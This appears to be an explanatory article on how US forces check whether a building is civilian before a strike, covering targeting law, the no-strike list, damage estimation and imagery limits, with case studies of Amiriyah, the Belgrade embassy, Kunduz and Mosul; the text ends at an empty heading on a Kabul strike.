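# Checking whether a building is civilian before an AI-assisted strike

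## How a building's status is checked before a strike

Before bombing a building, the attacking force has to find out what the building is being used for now and who is in or near it. The law of war permits attacks only on military objectives, so the building's current use determines whether the force may attack it. A building is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would offer a definite military advantage at the time. Every other building is civilian. Knowing who is in or near the building helps the force estimate how many civilians a lawful strike would probably kill, and whether using a smaller weapon or striking at another hour would spare some of them.

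The attacking side usually can't inspect a building in person, so staff rely on satellite images, drone video, intercepted communications, informants' reports and database entries, some of them many years old. More and more of this material reaches them through decision-support systems, software that gathers information, ranks it or makes recommendations while a person formally makes the decision. The use of these systems became publicly controversial after the US strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, but most of the checking procedure is older than the software.

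Outsiders can follow the US procedure in some detail because several of its rulebooks are public. In *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy*, Aftergood (2016) described one of them, a newly disclosed 230-page manual, and highlighted its bold-type warning that careless target development can, in extreme cases, backfire on the United States and its allies. The public editions date from 2015 to 2018, so details may have changed since.

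### The legal rules on doubt and verification

The main treaty text is Additional Protocol I, the 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions. Article 52(2) defines a military objective by its nature, location, purpose or use, judged by the circumstances at the time of the attack. A building that the army handed over to the health ministry five years ago does not qualify just because it used to be a barracks. A school where soldiers store ammunition may qualify now but stop qualifying once they remove the ammunition.

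Under Article 52(3), if there is doubt whether a place normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as a house, a school or a place of worship, is contributing to military action, the attacker must presume that it is not. The presumption takes effect only if somebody has that doubt, so a reviewer who mistakes a school for a barracks, and sees no reason to think otherwise, will not apply it.

Article 57(2)(a)(i) requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) interprets "feasible" as what is practicable or possible at the time, so the duty depends on the information, time and technical means available. A commander who relies on intelligence services, as in most attacks from a distance, must still judge how reliable their information is. *Lessons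 Learned* also cites the final report prepared at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia on NATO's 1999 bombing campaign, under which commanders must also set up an effective intelligence system and ensure that their forces use the available technical means to identify targets.

The United States has never ratified the Protocol, though it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) defines these as precautions that are practicable given the information reasonably available, taking into account both humanitarian and military considerations, which is close to the treaty reading. What is practicable depends on the time available, so a planner with six months can check far more than a pilot under fire. Neither definition settles how far an attacker may justify limited checks by citing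 a fast pace that it chose itself.

The US changed its position on doubtful cases in 2023. Earlier editions of the Defense Department's Law of War Manual, its main statement of how it interprets the law, denied that customary law contains a presumption of civilian status. The July 2023 revision requires commanders to presume that a person or object is protected unless the information available at the time indicates a military objective. This is closer to the treaty, but the tests still differ. Article 52(3) applies the presumption whenever there is doubt, whereas the manual's test depends on what the available information indicates, and that information can include a ten-year-old database entry. In 2015, the Joint Chiefs of Staff had already set a stricter rule for one kind of site, requiring staff to assume that a school, clinic or mosque inside a military installation serves its protected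 function unless they confirm otherwise.

### From database entry to launch

*Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's doctrine on targeting, describes a strike as a cycle of six phases: setting the commander's objectives, target development, analysis of the available weapons, assignment of forces, mission planning and execution, and assessment of the result. Most checks on a building's use take place during target development, with a final check during execution. For example, suppose a walled army compound of six buildings stands on the edge of a provincial town, and a corner building may have become a clinic for the townspeople.

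The compound starts as a record in the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), the US target database and official record of sites and their functions. Each record has an identification number, coordinates and a category code for the site's function, such as clinic, nursery school or grain elevator. The same database holds the no-strike list, which names protected sites that forces may not attack unless those sites lose their protection. Staff generate a first version of the list by searching for the protected codes, so it includes the clinic only if someone has recorded it as a clinic. Because the clinic stands inside a military compound, the Joint Chiefs of Staff want it drawn as a separate facility with its own outline and code. It may share the compound's identification number, in which case only the code, a suffix and usually the name distinguish the two. If nobody has entered the clinic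 separately, the database shows only an army compound with six buildings.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016) then set out eight steps, from nomination to upkeep. Analysts assemble a file on the compound's location, function and importance to the enemy. The compound becomes a candidate target only after a separate reviewer confirms that the file meets the standard.

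The next step is target vetting, a review of whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. The command sends the file to the intelligence agencies, usually the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (which handles imagery) and the National Security Agency (which handles intercepts). They review nine elements, including the site's location, its function, the buildings within it and the sources. Each agency then votes to concur, concur with comments, not concur, or abstain. An agency abstains when it has no expertise on this type of target or no intelligence of its own to check the claim against, so a site the agencies know little about tends to receive abstentions rather than objections. If an agency doesn't vote, staff may not record an abstention and must tell the person who validates the target that the agency did not respond.

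The Joint Chiefs of Staff suggest limiting each vetting session to about 20 candidates. They allow the agencies ten working days, or at most 48 hours when a command marks a request as expedited and justifies the urgency. A commander may skip vetting, but the Joint Chiefs' standards strongly advise against this because it raises the operational risk.

Target validation is a review of whether striking a target serves the commander's objectives and complies with the law and the rules of engagement. A legal adviser makes a recommendation, and the validation authority, typically the command's operations director or a representative, decides. Validation happens twice, once to approve the compound for planning and again to approve it for attack. The agencies vote on what the site is and leave all concerns about attacking it to validation. The lawyer therefore normally assesses whether the army compound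 described in the file is a lawful target. If the clinic is missing from the file, a correct legal answer about the compound as described will not reveal the omission. Staff remove a rejected candidate from the target lists for that plan, but this does not automatically protect it. It could go on the no-strike list "in certain cases".

Approved targets can sit on a list for years, and the two instructions set quite different clocks for keeping them up to date.

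| Time limit | What it applies to |
|---|---|
| 48 hours | Agencies' answers to an expedited vetting request |
| 10 working days | Agencies' answers to a routine vetting request |
| 90 days, or 180 with a waiver | Age of the imagery behind a collateral damage estimate |
| 12 months | Wait before staff should drop the protected record of a building that has turned military and shows no sign of turning back |
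| 3 years | Longest interval between reviews of the target lists for a standing war plan |
| Set by each command | Age of the intelligence behind a listed target |

If the intelligence on the compound is older than the command's own limit, the compound should come off the list until the agencies have vetted it again and the command has revalidated it. Otherwise, the Joint Chiefs of Staff require new vetting only for targets whose function has visibly changed. This rule saves work for scarce analysts, but an unnoticed change triggers no new vetting. The 90-day limit does not solve this problem because it applies to the image used to estimate damage. According to a footnote in the no-strike instruction, it sets no standard for refreshing the database, so an analyst can pair a recent photograph with a very old description.

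Collateral damage estimation, the procedure for predicting harm to civilians and civilian buildings near a target, consists of five questions. Has someone positively identified the target? Are there protected people or objects within range of the weapon's effects? Would another weapon or method spare them and still achieve the attack's purpose? If not, how many civilians will the attack probably kill or injure? Is that harm excessive compared with the military gain, or does a higher commander need to decide?

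In practice the analyst outlines the target on an image and draws a hazard area around it. The first radius is deliberately crude, wide enough for almost any non-nuclear weapon in the US inventory. If no protected object lies inside, the estimate is "low" and the work stops. If the clinic lies inside, the estimate is "high", and the analyst moves to the next of five levels, each with a more specific weapon and tighter restrictions, such as a fuze that delays the explosion until the bomb is inside the building. Each radius combines the reach of the warhead with the total error of the shot, for which the Joint Chiefs of Staff use the formula

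TE90 = √(CE90² + TLE90²)

CE90 is the radius around the aimpoint within which 90 percent of the munitions should land, and TLE90 is the equivalent measure of error in locating the target. A delivery error of 4 metres and a location error of 3 metres give a combined error of 5 metres. At the first three levels, the hazard radius is set so that an unprotected person standing at its edge has less than a 10 percent chance of a serious wound. At the fourth, the threshold is less than 1 percent damage to neighbouring structures. Analysts estimate casualties only at the fifth level, using population-density tables. The formula has no term for the chance that the compound has been misidentified in its record.

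The commander approves the final list of prioritised targets. Sensitive targets may go up to the Secretary of Defense or the President. Under the 2015 instruction, a target counted as sensitive if its estimated civilian casualties exceeded a cutoff number set for the operation. US doctrine dropped the number in 2018. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch told Defense Daily, a trade publication, that without such a number, nothing forces commanders to discuss how many civilian casualties are acceptable. The Pentagon replies that its estimation process is rigorous and that it routinely updates the method.

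Shortly before launch, staff have to check the target against the latest no-strike list and identify it a second time. It is harder to establish how thorough this check is in practice. According to former military officials and unnamed people quoted by Albergotti (2026) in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, human reviewers go over each planned target 24 to 48 hours ahead. If they notice an anomaly, they pass it on for change detection, in which software compares images of the place from different dates. On that account, the tool best suited to revealing a new wall or gate is used only after a person has noticed something odd.

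### When there is less time

The compound is a deliberate target, chosen and prepared before the operation. Forces find or approve a dynamic target too late for the planned cycle and strike it at short notice, usually within the current 24 hours. The U.S. Air Force's *Annex 3-60 Targeting* separates the two by the time available and calls it a mistake to put buildings in one group and vehicles in the other. Planners can schedule an attack on most mobile targets, and a building can become a dynamic target within minutes if a wanted commander walks into it.

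Staff make fewer checks when a strike is urgent. They must still run a dynamic target against the no-strike list, but the damage estimate may be a spoken judgement by a forward observer, a controller on the ground or the aircrew. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call this field version a "degraded mode" that creates more risk, and normally exclude the more detailed fourth-level analysis from it. They ordinarily require a command to take a site off the no-strike list before attacking it, but waive this step if intelligence confirms military use and the strike cannot wait, or if troops are taking fire from the building. The detailed procedures for dynamic strikes, in ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), have restricted distribution, so outsiders cannot tell how much checking they now require.

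Lack of time is a weaker explanation for a mistake when the target is a fixed site that has been on a list for years. There may be only a few hours before launch, but the command could have checked the site at any time in the earlier months.

### What satellites and drones can show

A satellite image captures only a few seconds, and how much it shows about a building's use depends first on resolution, the width of ground that one pixel covers. The sharpest commercial images have pixels of about 30 centimetres; the figures for military satellites are secret. At 30 centimetres, a car measures roughly 15 pixels by 6, and a person seen from above covers one or two. Walls, gates, paths and the coloured surface of a sports court are clearly visible, but the lettering on a signboard is unreadable and a soldier can't be distinguished from a nurse. Coarser imagery is unsafe even for locating a building.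 The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that coordinates taken from image sets with 5- or 10-metre pixels are too inaccurate for the automated tools that check a strike against protected sites.

The viewing angle also affects what analysts can see. From straight above, they see roofs and courtyards but hardly any doors or windows. A slanted view shows the façades, but the ground is blurrier and tall objects hide strips of it. When the satellite is 30 degrees off the vertical, a 3-metre wall hides about 1.7 metres of ground behind it. At 45 degrees, it hides 3 metres.

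Revisit time, the interval before a satellite can photograph the same place again, may be days for a single satellite or hours for a large constellation. Cloud or competing demands can lengthen it. Many imaging satellites also cross a given place at about the same local time on every pass, often in mid-morning, so a series of pictures can repeatedly show an empty schoolyard because the children are in class.

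An image on file can be out of date within ninety days, because the people using a building can change even when its structure doesn't. A picture taken in July won't show a school that opens in September, and displaced families can move into a disused warehouse overnight.

Drones make up for some of the limits of satellite images. A surveillance drone can circle for many hours and send continuous video, which analysts use to build a "pattern of life", a record of who comes and goes at a place over time. Parents at a gate every morning at half past seven are better evidence of a school than the building's appearance from above. But a camera zoomed in far enough to follow people at one gate misses the next street, and a crew watching a compound's main entrance may never see patients using a side door. The drone also has to fly near its subject, within reach of air defences. Iranian forces shot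 down a large US surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz in June 2019. In the opening hours of a war with a state that can shoot down such drones, reviewers may have only satellite images, while long-range missiles let the attacker hit places that no drone has watched.

Neither source directly shows how a building is being used. The physical signs of a school or clinic, such as a dividing wall, a separate gate to the street or a playground, show how someone once fitted out the building, and analysts have to infer its current use. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026) lists painted walls, play areas and sports fields among the marks that identified one building as a school, and a good satellite image could plausibly show all of these. The paper also lists school bags and brightly coloured shoes, which are far too small to see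 in a satellite image and must have come from photographs taken on the ground.

The inference can also be wrong in both directions. Soldiers may move into a school without touching the playground, and families may shelter in a barracks that looks as it always did. The signs can still raise doubt, which is all that the presumption in Article 52(3) requires. A playground beside a supposed barracks block is reason enough to stop and check, though the lack of one proves nothing. Here too, whether a qualified person checks depends partly on time. For the damage estimate, the Joint Chiefs of Staff want a trained imagery analyst to judge what the surrounding structures are for "if time permits".

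### Two kinds of error

Attackers can kill civilians because they misidentified the target, or because they identified it correctly but failed to see who was nearby. In the invented compound, a planner who aims at the corner building believing it is a barracks, when it is a clinic, has made the first mistake. The weapon may work perfectly, and the damage estimate won't reveal the error, because it treats the corner building as the target and only counts civilians around it. The estimated civilian harm can therefore be "low" even when the clinic is full of patients.

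According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, feedback from operations indicates that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets. The claim appears in a footnote without figures, but the Joint Chiefs write the rules and see the reports. The same 2015 edition reworded the first of the five questions to clarify that identifying the target is not primarily the damage analyst's job. The analyst confirms that someone else has identified the target, then begins the damage calculation.

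The law also treats the two errors differently. Harm to people near a genuine military objective is incidental, and the commander must weigh it against the expected military advantage. If the building was misidentified, there is no advantage to weigh. The Asser Institute applies this distinction to a school that was itself the target of a precision strike. It considers the school's destruction a direct attack rather than collateral damage, and says the legal dispute is then about whether the attackers took feasible precautions and what they knew.

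The estimation method leaves out passing cars, pedestrians and anyone else nearby whose presence staff cannot predict with reasonable certainty. The Joint Chiefs of Staff recommend pattern-of-life analysis to find gatherings of civilians, and describe the estimates as perishable. An estimate made on Thursday for an empty street does not cover a funeral there on Saturday, and staff will learn of the funeral in time only if somebody is watching the street.

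## 1991–2003: maps, satellite images and the no-strike list

US forces made both kinds of error in the 1990s, before they had software to combine or rank the evidence. In Baghdad in 1991, they bombed a bunker that planners took for a command post, not knowing that hundreds of civilians were sleeping in it. In Belgrade in 1999, they bombed the Chinese embassy, believing it was a military procurement office.

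### The Amiriyah shelter

Iraq built the concrete bunker in Amiriyah, a residential district of Baghdad, as an air-raid shelter during its war with Iran in the 1980s. US planners knew this, but concluded during the 1991 Gulf War that the government had converted it into a command post. The Pentagon's 1992 report to Congress on the war mentions camouflage, barbed wire, secured entrances and armed guards. People must be able to enter a public shelter quickly, so the wire and guards seemed to rule out civilian use.

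On 13 February 1991, US aircraft dropped two laser-guided bombs through the roof. Estimates of civilian deaths range from about 200 to more than 400. The Pentagon said that the Iraqi authorities had been letting civilians, apparently officers' families, spend nights on the level above the command centre, and that the planners did not know. Local residents told Middle East Watch, a human rights group, that the building was plainly marked as a shelter and that many people had used it throughout the air war. Even if the Pentagon's account is right, the wire and camouflage could show only that someone was guarding the building, and a daytime photograph would have missed families who came after dark.

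### How a street address became the wrong building

In March 1999, the month NATO began its air campaign against Yugoslavia, CIA officers started considering the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement as a target. It was the only target the agency picked in the eleven-week campaign, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA's One Choice of Target in War Led to Embassy Blast* (1999). The agency's director, George Tenet, later told Congress in the CIA's *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999) that the agency did not normally put together target packages with coordinates on its own and that its officers had no written procedure to follow.

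They had the right street address, Bulevar Umetnosti 2 in New Belgrade. But satellite-guided bombs need coordinates, so in mid-April an intelligence officer tried to find the address on two commercial city maps, from 1989 and 1996, and a US government map from 1997. None of them marked the directorate.

The officer therefore estimated where number 2 was. Pickering, President Clinton's envoy, described the method when he presented the US findings to the Chinese government (*Pickering on Embassy Bombing*, 1999). The officer began with three buildings that were labelled on the maps and whose street numbers the officer knew: the Hyatt hotel, the Intercontinental hotel and the headquarters of the Serbian Socialist Party. All three stood about a mile east of Bulevar Umetnosti. The officer drew parallel lines from them to the boulevard and assumed that a building there had the same number as the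 building at the other end of the line.

This method works only if parallel streets share one numbering sequence, keep odd and even numbers on the same sides, and continue the sequence when a street changes its name. Several of these conditions did not hold. The method led the officer to the Chinese embassy, on a small side street about 300 metres from the directorate.

Soldiers learn the technique, called intersection and resection, to find the rough position of things they can't reach. It was unsuitable for choosing where a bomb should land, but the target package gave reviewers the coordinates without any warning that the officer had used it.

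Around midnight on 7 May, a B-2 bomber that had flown from Missouri dropped five 2,000-pound bombs on those coordinates, killing three Chinese journalists and injuring about 20 embassy staff. The crew could not have seen a flag from that height in the dark. Pickering told the Chinese government that the bombs hit the building they were aimed at.

### Why the reviews missed the embassy

The Chinese embassy had moved from Old Belgrade in 1996. A 1997 US government map still showed it at the old site and showed an unnamed building at the new one. The intelligence and military databases were also out of date, and placed the embassy about four miles from its actual location.

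American diplomats had visited the embassy's new building, and its address was in the telephone directory and on the diplomatic list. A 1997 intelligence report also gave the address, but the report was mainly about something else, and nobody copied the address into the databases. According to the CIA statement, those databases existed to catalogue targets, so embassies received little attention. Staff saw database upkeep as unrewarding, and managers often cut it first when resources were short.

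The CIA considered the package at three meetings without discussing how the officer had found the location. Staff at US European Command and at the Pentagon then looked for protected sites nearby and found none. They also studied satellite images, which showed no flags, seals or other markings on the building. Many embassies look like office blocks from above, so the lack of markings was very weak evidence that the building wasn't an embassy, and it didn't lead anyone to ask who worked there.

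European Command's database check compared the coordinates in the package with coordinates that mapping-agency analysts had entered in the database. Tenet called this circular, because the two could match and both be wrong. Pickering explained that the "no-hit list" of protected sites also repeated the embassy's old address, because nobody had compiled it independently of the target databases. The number of reviews made the target look well checked, although all relied on the same records. A single correct entry for the embassy would have exposed the mistake, because the target's coordinates would have fallen on a protected building.

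In *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999*, Hamre (1999), then deputy secretary of defense, told Congress that the senior officials who approved targets asked about military value and likely civilian harm but assumed the location was correct. He thought they would have challenged the location if the target folder had described how it was determined. One remedy he suggested was to include that description, with stricter standards for city office buildings than for places such as oil refineries, which are easy to recognise in a photograph.

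Hamre also told Congress that such errors were rare. NATO had attacked more than 900 targets and caused unintended damage in 30 cases. In ten, the weapon damaged its intended target and also killed civilians. Three came from people identifying the wrong target and two from mechanical faults, and investigators had not yet explained 14. Hamre called the embassy the only target misidentified during target development. With nearly half the cases unexplained, that conclusion was provisional, and his figures can't confirm or refute the Joint Chiefs' later claim that most collateral damage incidents begin with a misidentified target.

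### The officer who had doubts

One intelligence officer suspected that the location was wrong, according to Tenet's testimony in the CIA statement. The officer's job did not involve this target, and he heard of the nomination by chance. He remembered seeing information a few years earlier that placed the directorate's headquarters a block away.

On Tuesday 4 May he telephoned an officer at the Naples task force responsible for the target and said he was trying to resolve the discrepancy. That evening he found information that supported his suspicion, but did not manage to pass it on before leaving for two days of training. He did not yet know that the building was on the target list.

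He returned on Friday afternoon, 7 May, and learned that the strike was due that night. He could not reach the officer he had spoken to on Tuesday. A second officer in Naples told him the aircraft was already on its way. He tried to explain that the building might not be the headquarters, but the staff in Europe later said they thought he meant it was another of the directorate's properties and an equally lawful target. Accounts of the call differ. No senior manager heard of the problem before the bombs fell.

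The officer suspected that the target was the wrong building, but never that it was an embassy. His suspicion should have been enough to stop the strike, since nobody had evidence that the building actually targeted was a military objective. But he was calling colleagues at his own level on his own initiative, and neither Tenet nor Pickering mentions any procedure for suspending an approved target because of such a doubt.

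### The tribunal's review

The United States apologised and agreed to pay $28 million to the Chinese government and $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six senior managers. China rejected the American explanation of the bombing.

In 2000 a committee advising the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia tribunal (ICTY) considered whether to open a criminal investigation. In its *Final Report to the Prosecutor*, the committee had no doubt that the embassy was a civilian object, but it advised against an investigation. It reasoned that the aircrew bore no responsibility because others had given them the wrong target. It also thought it inappropriate to hold senior leaders criminally responsible when officials of another agency had given them wrong information.

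The committee's legal standard made a prosecution difficult. The committee held that an unlawful attack is a crime only if someone acted intentionally or recklessly, not just negligently. It described the duty to verify a target as "high but not absolute", and argued that a few failures do not prove precautions inadequate if they have worked in a very high percentage of cases. That argument is more useful for defending the targeting system as a whole than for judging this strike, in which someone used an unsuitable method and nobody asked about it.

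The committee's conclusions on the embassy also cover only the aircrew and the senior leaders. They do not consider whether the officials who located the target, or those who approved the package at the CIA, had been reckless. On the published facts, these officials' conduct looks more like carelessness than recklessness, but the committee relied almost entirely on public documents. It did not speak to anyone who had directed or flown the campaign, and it generally assumed that NATO's press statements were honest. When the prosecutor's office asked NATO about specific incidents, NATO replied only in general terms.

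Amnesty International criticised NATO's conduct of the campaign. According to IWPR, a news organisation that followed the tribunal, the prosecutor, Carla del Ponte, replied that Amnesty might not have all the information the committee had. She added that a prosecutor needs evidence that can prove a case beyond reasonable doubt. Her first point is the weaker one because much of the committee's material was public.

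### Rebuilding the no-strike list

The U.S. military had lists of protected places before it bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. The Air Force's *USAF Intel Targeting Guide* includes a joint no-fire target list from the Gulf War, and the officials who reviewed targets in 1999 had a no-hit list. Hamre thought such lists were a sound idea and blamed the mistake on poor upkeep. After the bombing, the intelligence agencies set up a faster procedure for urgent database corrections, and the government required its departments to report whenever a foreign embassy opened or moved.

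Ten years later the Joint Chiefs of Staff combined their directives on no-strike policy and damage estimation into one instruction, CJCSI 3160.01, which sorts protected sites into two categories. Category I, the core of the no-strike list, covers the most sensitive sites, including embassies, religious and cultural sites, hospitals, schools, refugee camps, prisons, and dams whose destruction would flood civilian areas. Category II covers the rest, such as homes, markets, sports grounds, power stations and food stores. Category II sites may or may not be on the list.

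The 2009 instruction also addressed the location problem seen in Belgrade. It requires protected sites to be located as accurately as targets, asks for satellite-positioning coordinates of the centre and corners, and calls street addresses "of little use". Commands must compare the target list with the no-strike list whenever either changes. They may add a site reported to be at risk to the no-strike list before anyone has verified it.

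The rules for upkeep are looser, and some of the wording changed when the Joint Chiefs of Staff reissued the instruction in 2015.

| Subject | 2009 edition | 2015 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Updating the no-strike list | At least once a year | Procedures set by each command |
| Scope of reviews | May cover only additions and deletions | May cover only additions and deletions |
| Buildings of unknown use | Included in Category II | Absent from the Category II descriptions |
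| Warning before attacking a protected site that has turned military | Stated for no-strike sites in general | Stated for hospitals |

The change in the third row does not prove that analysts stopped protecting buildings of unknown use. A rule protecting such buildings would not have saved the embassy, because the file wrongly listed it as the directorate, so its use did not appear to be unknown.

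The limit on reviews matters more. Both editions justify it on the grounds that staff have already verified the original entries. But the embassy's old entry was correct until the embassy moved. A review limited to additions and deletions would miss such an entry unless somebody had already reported the move. The DIA itself checks for faults such as coordinates that only mark the centre of a city, duplicate identification numbers and wrong category codes, but an outdated entry can have none of these.

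In 2009, the Joint Chiefs of Staff also encouraged commands to generate the no-strike list automatically from the database. If the responsible authority approves the category codes and the automated process, the resulting list counts as approved. Planners therefore get corrections quickly, but a list can be approved without anyone reading its entries.

Analysts are to concentrate first on areas around existing targets. If they have no target list or other designated area, they start with the national capital, then move to regional capitals, large cities and finally towns of 20,000 people or fewer. When they check records by type, they start with diplomatic buildings, ahead of medical sites and civilian schools. Putting diplomatic buildings first would have helped in Belgrade, but a primary school in a small town comes well down both lists.

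### Damage estimates built on the same records

The damage-estimation method in the same instruction also depends on these records. Its fifth level, the casualty estimate, uses population-density tables that the Joint Chiefs of Staff direct commands to obtain from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre. According to Defense Daily, the later edition that commands use, 3160.01C, is classified.

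An analyst applying the method in Belgrade would not have found the embassy in the hazard area, because the records placed it four miles away. Nearby housing might have led the analyst to the higher levels, to find a weapon and fuze that would spare the neighbours by confining the explosion to the target building, which was in fact the embassy.

The method handles part of the Amiriyah problem better, because it includes civilians inside a dual-use site, one with both a military and a civilian function, in its estimate of civilian casualties. If planners had recorded the bunker as both a command post and a shelter, they would have had to estimate how many people might be sleeping there. But they had concluded that it was no longer a shelter, and a record based on that conclusion would have given an analyst no reason to look for families inside.

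Both tools therefore protect only places that somebody has recorded correctly. The reporting rule introduced after Belgrade makes it easier to keep embassy records correct, because a government can tell Washington that its embassy has moved. The Joint Chiefs also ask other US departments, allies and aid organisations to report the places they know about. A local clinic or school in an enemy country is unlikely to send its coordinates to a US command, so an analyst has to notice it.

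## 2003–2021: drone video and urgent strikes

After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US forces came to rely on live drone video, which staff watched from thousands of miles away. The video gave analysts a chance to notice errors and omissions in the databases. If a record listed a clinic as a barracks, somebody watching patients come and go would presumably see the mistake and stop the strike.

In 2014 the United States began bombing Islamic State (ISIS) in Iraq and Syria. Remote operations centres called strike cells used live video to direct most of the strikes. President Obama called the bombing "the most precise air campaign in history". Khan's New York Times investigation, *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (2021), reported that some cells boasted that they understood the battlefield as well as if they had been there. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page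 reprints the investigation.

The cells mostly struck dynamic targets. Analysts might film a deliberate target for weeks or months, but strikes on these targets became rarer as the war went on. Crews therefore often had only as much video as the fighting gave them time to record. More time would not necessarily have prevented mistakes. Before three well-documented failures, observers had watched for 68 minutes in Kunduz, eight hours in Kabul and three days in Mosul.

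### Kunduz: a hospital on the no-strike list

The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders) opened a trauma hospital in Kunduz, northern Afghanistan, in 2011. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, put the hospital on the no-strike list in October 2014. When the Taliban captured the city in September 2015, MSF sent the hospital's coordinates to several US and Afghan commands.

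Early on 3 October, a US gunship destroyed the hospital's main building. Hickman (2016), the general who led the US inquiry, put the toll at 30 dead and 37 wounded in *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres*. Doctors Without Borders later counted 42 dead, including 14 of its own staff. Hickman found that at least five headquarters had known where the hospital was.

None of them got that information to the aircraft in time. The gunship, a crewed AC-130U, took off 69 minutes early because American troops had come under attack, so the crew left without the usual briefing or current documents. On the way, one of the plane's main communications systems failed. According to U.S. Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*, the crew had no ready access to the no-strike database during the strike. Over the city, the pilot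 had to avoid a threat from the ground and moved to a position where the plane's cameras located coordinates less accurately.

The crew was supporting US special forces who were holding a police compound in the city with Afghan troops. Other Afghan forces planned to clear a compound belonging to the National Directorate of Security (NDS), Afghanistan's intelligence agency, which insurgents then controlled. An American controller on the ground radioed the correct coordinates of the NDS compound, but the plane was far away, and its camera pointed at a field more than 300 metres from the compound.

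The crew looked for something nearby that made more sense as a target. They found a large complex, the hospital, about 300 metres southwest of the field. The navigator asked whether this was the target, and about 15 seconds later the controller said it was. Neither the controller nor his commander, who had asked the Afghans, could see either compound. A crew member updated the fire-control system with the hospital's position.

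The information about the hospital was lost at this step. The crew had new coordinates for the complex they were watching, but they did not compare them with the no-strike list or send them to any higher headquarters until seconds before they fired. Checking the list would probably have identified the hospital, because the database held its correct location, unlike in Belgrade, where it held the embassy's old one.

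The crew nearly found the mistake themselves. When the plane moved directly overhead, the camera operator entered the original coordinates again, and the camera settled on the real NDS compound, which reminded him of a county prison. He told the others he wanted to be completely sure before they declared anyone hostile. The navigator acknowledged this. But when the controller said he had great confidence in his coordinates, the navigator replied that they led to an open field, without mentioning that they now led to a different compound.

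He asked for a description of the target instead. Through an interpreter, the commander and the controller, the Afghans described a walled compound with several buildings and an arched gate on its north side. Many compounds in an Afghan city have walls and several buildings, so the crew concentrated on the gate. The hospital had a covered entrance to the north, while the NDS compound had a vehicle gate only to the south. The crew relied on the vague description over the correct coordinates, and one member later wrote that it had made them "100%" certain.

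The crew counted nine men walking between the buildings and could see nobody carrying anything, but this did not change their minds. The controller replied that the Taliban held the compound, so the nine were hostile. Hickman considered this a direct violation of the command's tactical guidance. The controller was also assuming that the crew had the right compound, which was in doubt.

Higher headquarters were no better able to notice the error. The special operations headquarters thought the Afghans were going to a prison in the south of the city and had a drone watching it. The ground commander authorised the strike because he believed the Afghan convoy was under fire near its objective, but the convoy was still at the airfield, about 9 kilometres away by road.

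The crew fired 211 rounds in 30 minutes. MSF staff began calling US officials 11 minutes after the first shot, but the commands took almost 20 minutes to realise which building the plane was hitting.

Investigators identified 16 service members for possible discipline. Senior officers imposed only administrative penalties, including reprimands and removal from command. The US commander in Afghanistan concluded that some of those involved had broken the law of armed conflict but not committed a war crime. US Central Command said "war crime" is typically reserved for intentional acts. The committee that reviewed the Belgrade bombing had used a broader test, which also covered recklessness.

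### Mosul: the families indoors

In Mosul, the aircrew hit the intended building, but nobody on their side knew who was inside. On the morning of 17 March 2017, Iraqi counter-terrorism troops were advancing into al-Jadida, an ISIS-held district in the west of the city, and two snipers were firing at them from the second floor of a large house. Air Force Times (2017) reported that an Iraqi air controller requested a strike and a coalition officer in Erbil approved it. A US aircraft dropped one 500-pound bomb, and the house collapsed.

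The American general who investigated found that 101 civilians had died on the lower floors and four more next door (Isler, 2017, *Executive Summary of the Investigation of the Alleged Civilian Casualty Incident*). He could not establish what had happened to another 36 people who may have been in the building.

Iraqi soldiers had watched the sector continuously for three days, with a direct view of the house, and coalition aircraft had been watching the district too. They had seen ISIS fighters force families out of their homes, but not a well-known resident inviting the displaced families into his house, or the families going in. ISIS fighters had knocked holes in the walls between buildings to move about unseen. The fighters knew about the families, and warned the next-door neighbour to leave by the morning of the strike.

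A pattern of life compiled from the air covers only people who go outdoors, and families sheltering from a battle have good reason to stay inside. An observer who sees families leaving a district, and nobody arriving, can easily conclude that the houses are empty when they are not. To limit harm to the neighbourhood, the officer in Erbil had checked older reports on where civilians lived and chosen a delayed fuze to confine the damage to the second floor. He did not know that more than a hundred people were downstairs.

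Isler blamed the collapse on explosives that ISIS had stored in the house. His engineers estimated that the bomb, which contained 192 pounds of explosive, should have damaged at most a fifth of the building, at the front of the second floor. But the crater and the worst damage were at the back. Samples from the site contained PETN and nitroglycerin, which did not match the bomb's filling. His experts estimated that the house had held more than four times as much explosive as the bomb. *ISIS-Planted Explosives Caused Civilian Deaths in Mosul Strike* (Garamone, 2017) reported Isler's statement that an Iraqi investigation had reached the same conclusion.

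Early death tolls varied widely. A US military record published by Airwars (2022), a British group that tracks civilian deaths, lists claims of 230 to 520 dead. The Iraqi military counted 61 dead and blamed ISIS, while Iraqi civil defence workers at the scene reported at least 137 bodies. The civil defence figure is close to Isler's if the 36 missing people also died.

Amnesty International argued in July 2017 that a 500-pound bomb was clearly excessive against two snipers, whether or not it set off other explosives. The position of the crater is good evidence of a second explosion, although the investigator belonged to the military that dropped the bomb. That evidence does not address Amnesty's objection to the choice of weapon in a district where civilians were trapped.

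### Kabul: eight hours behind a white car

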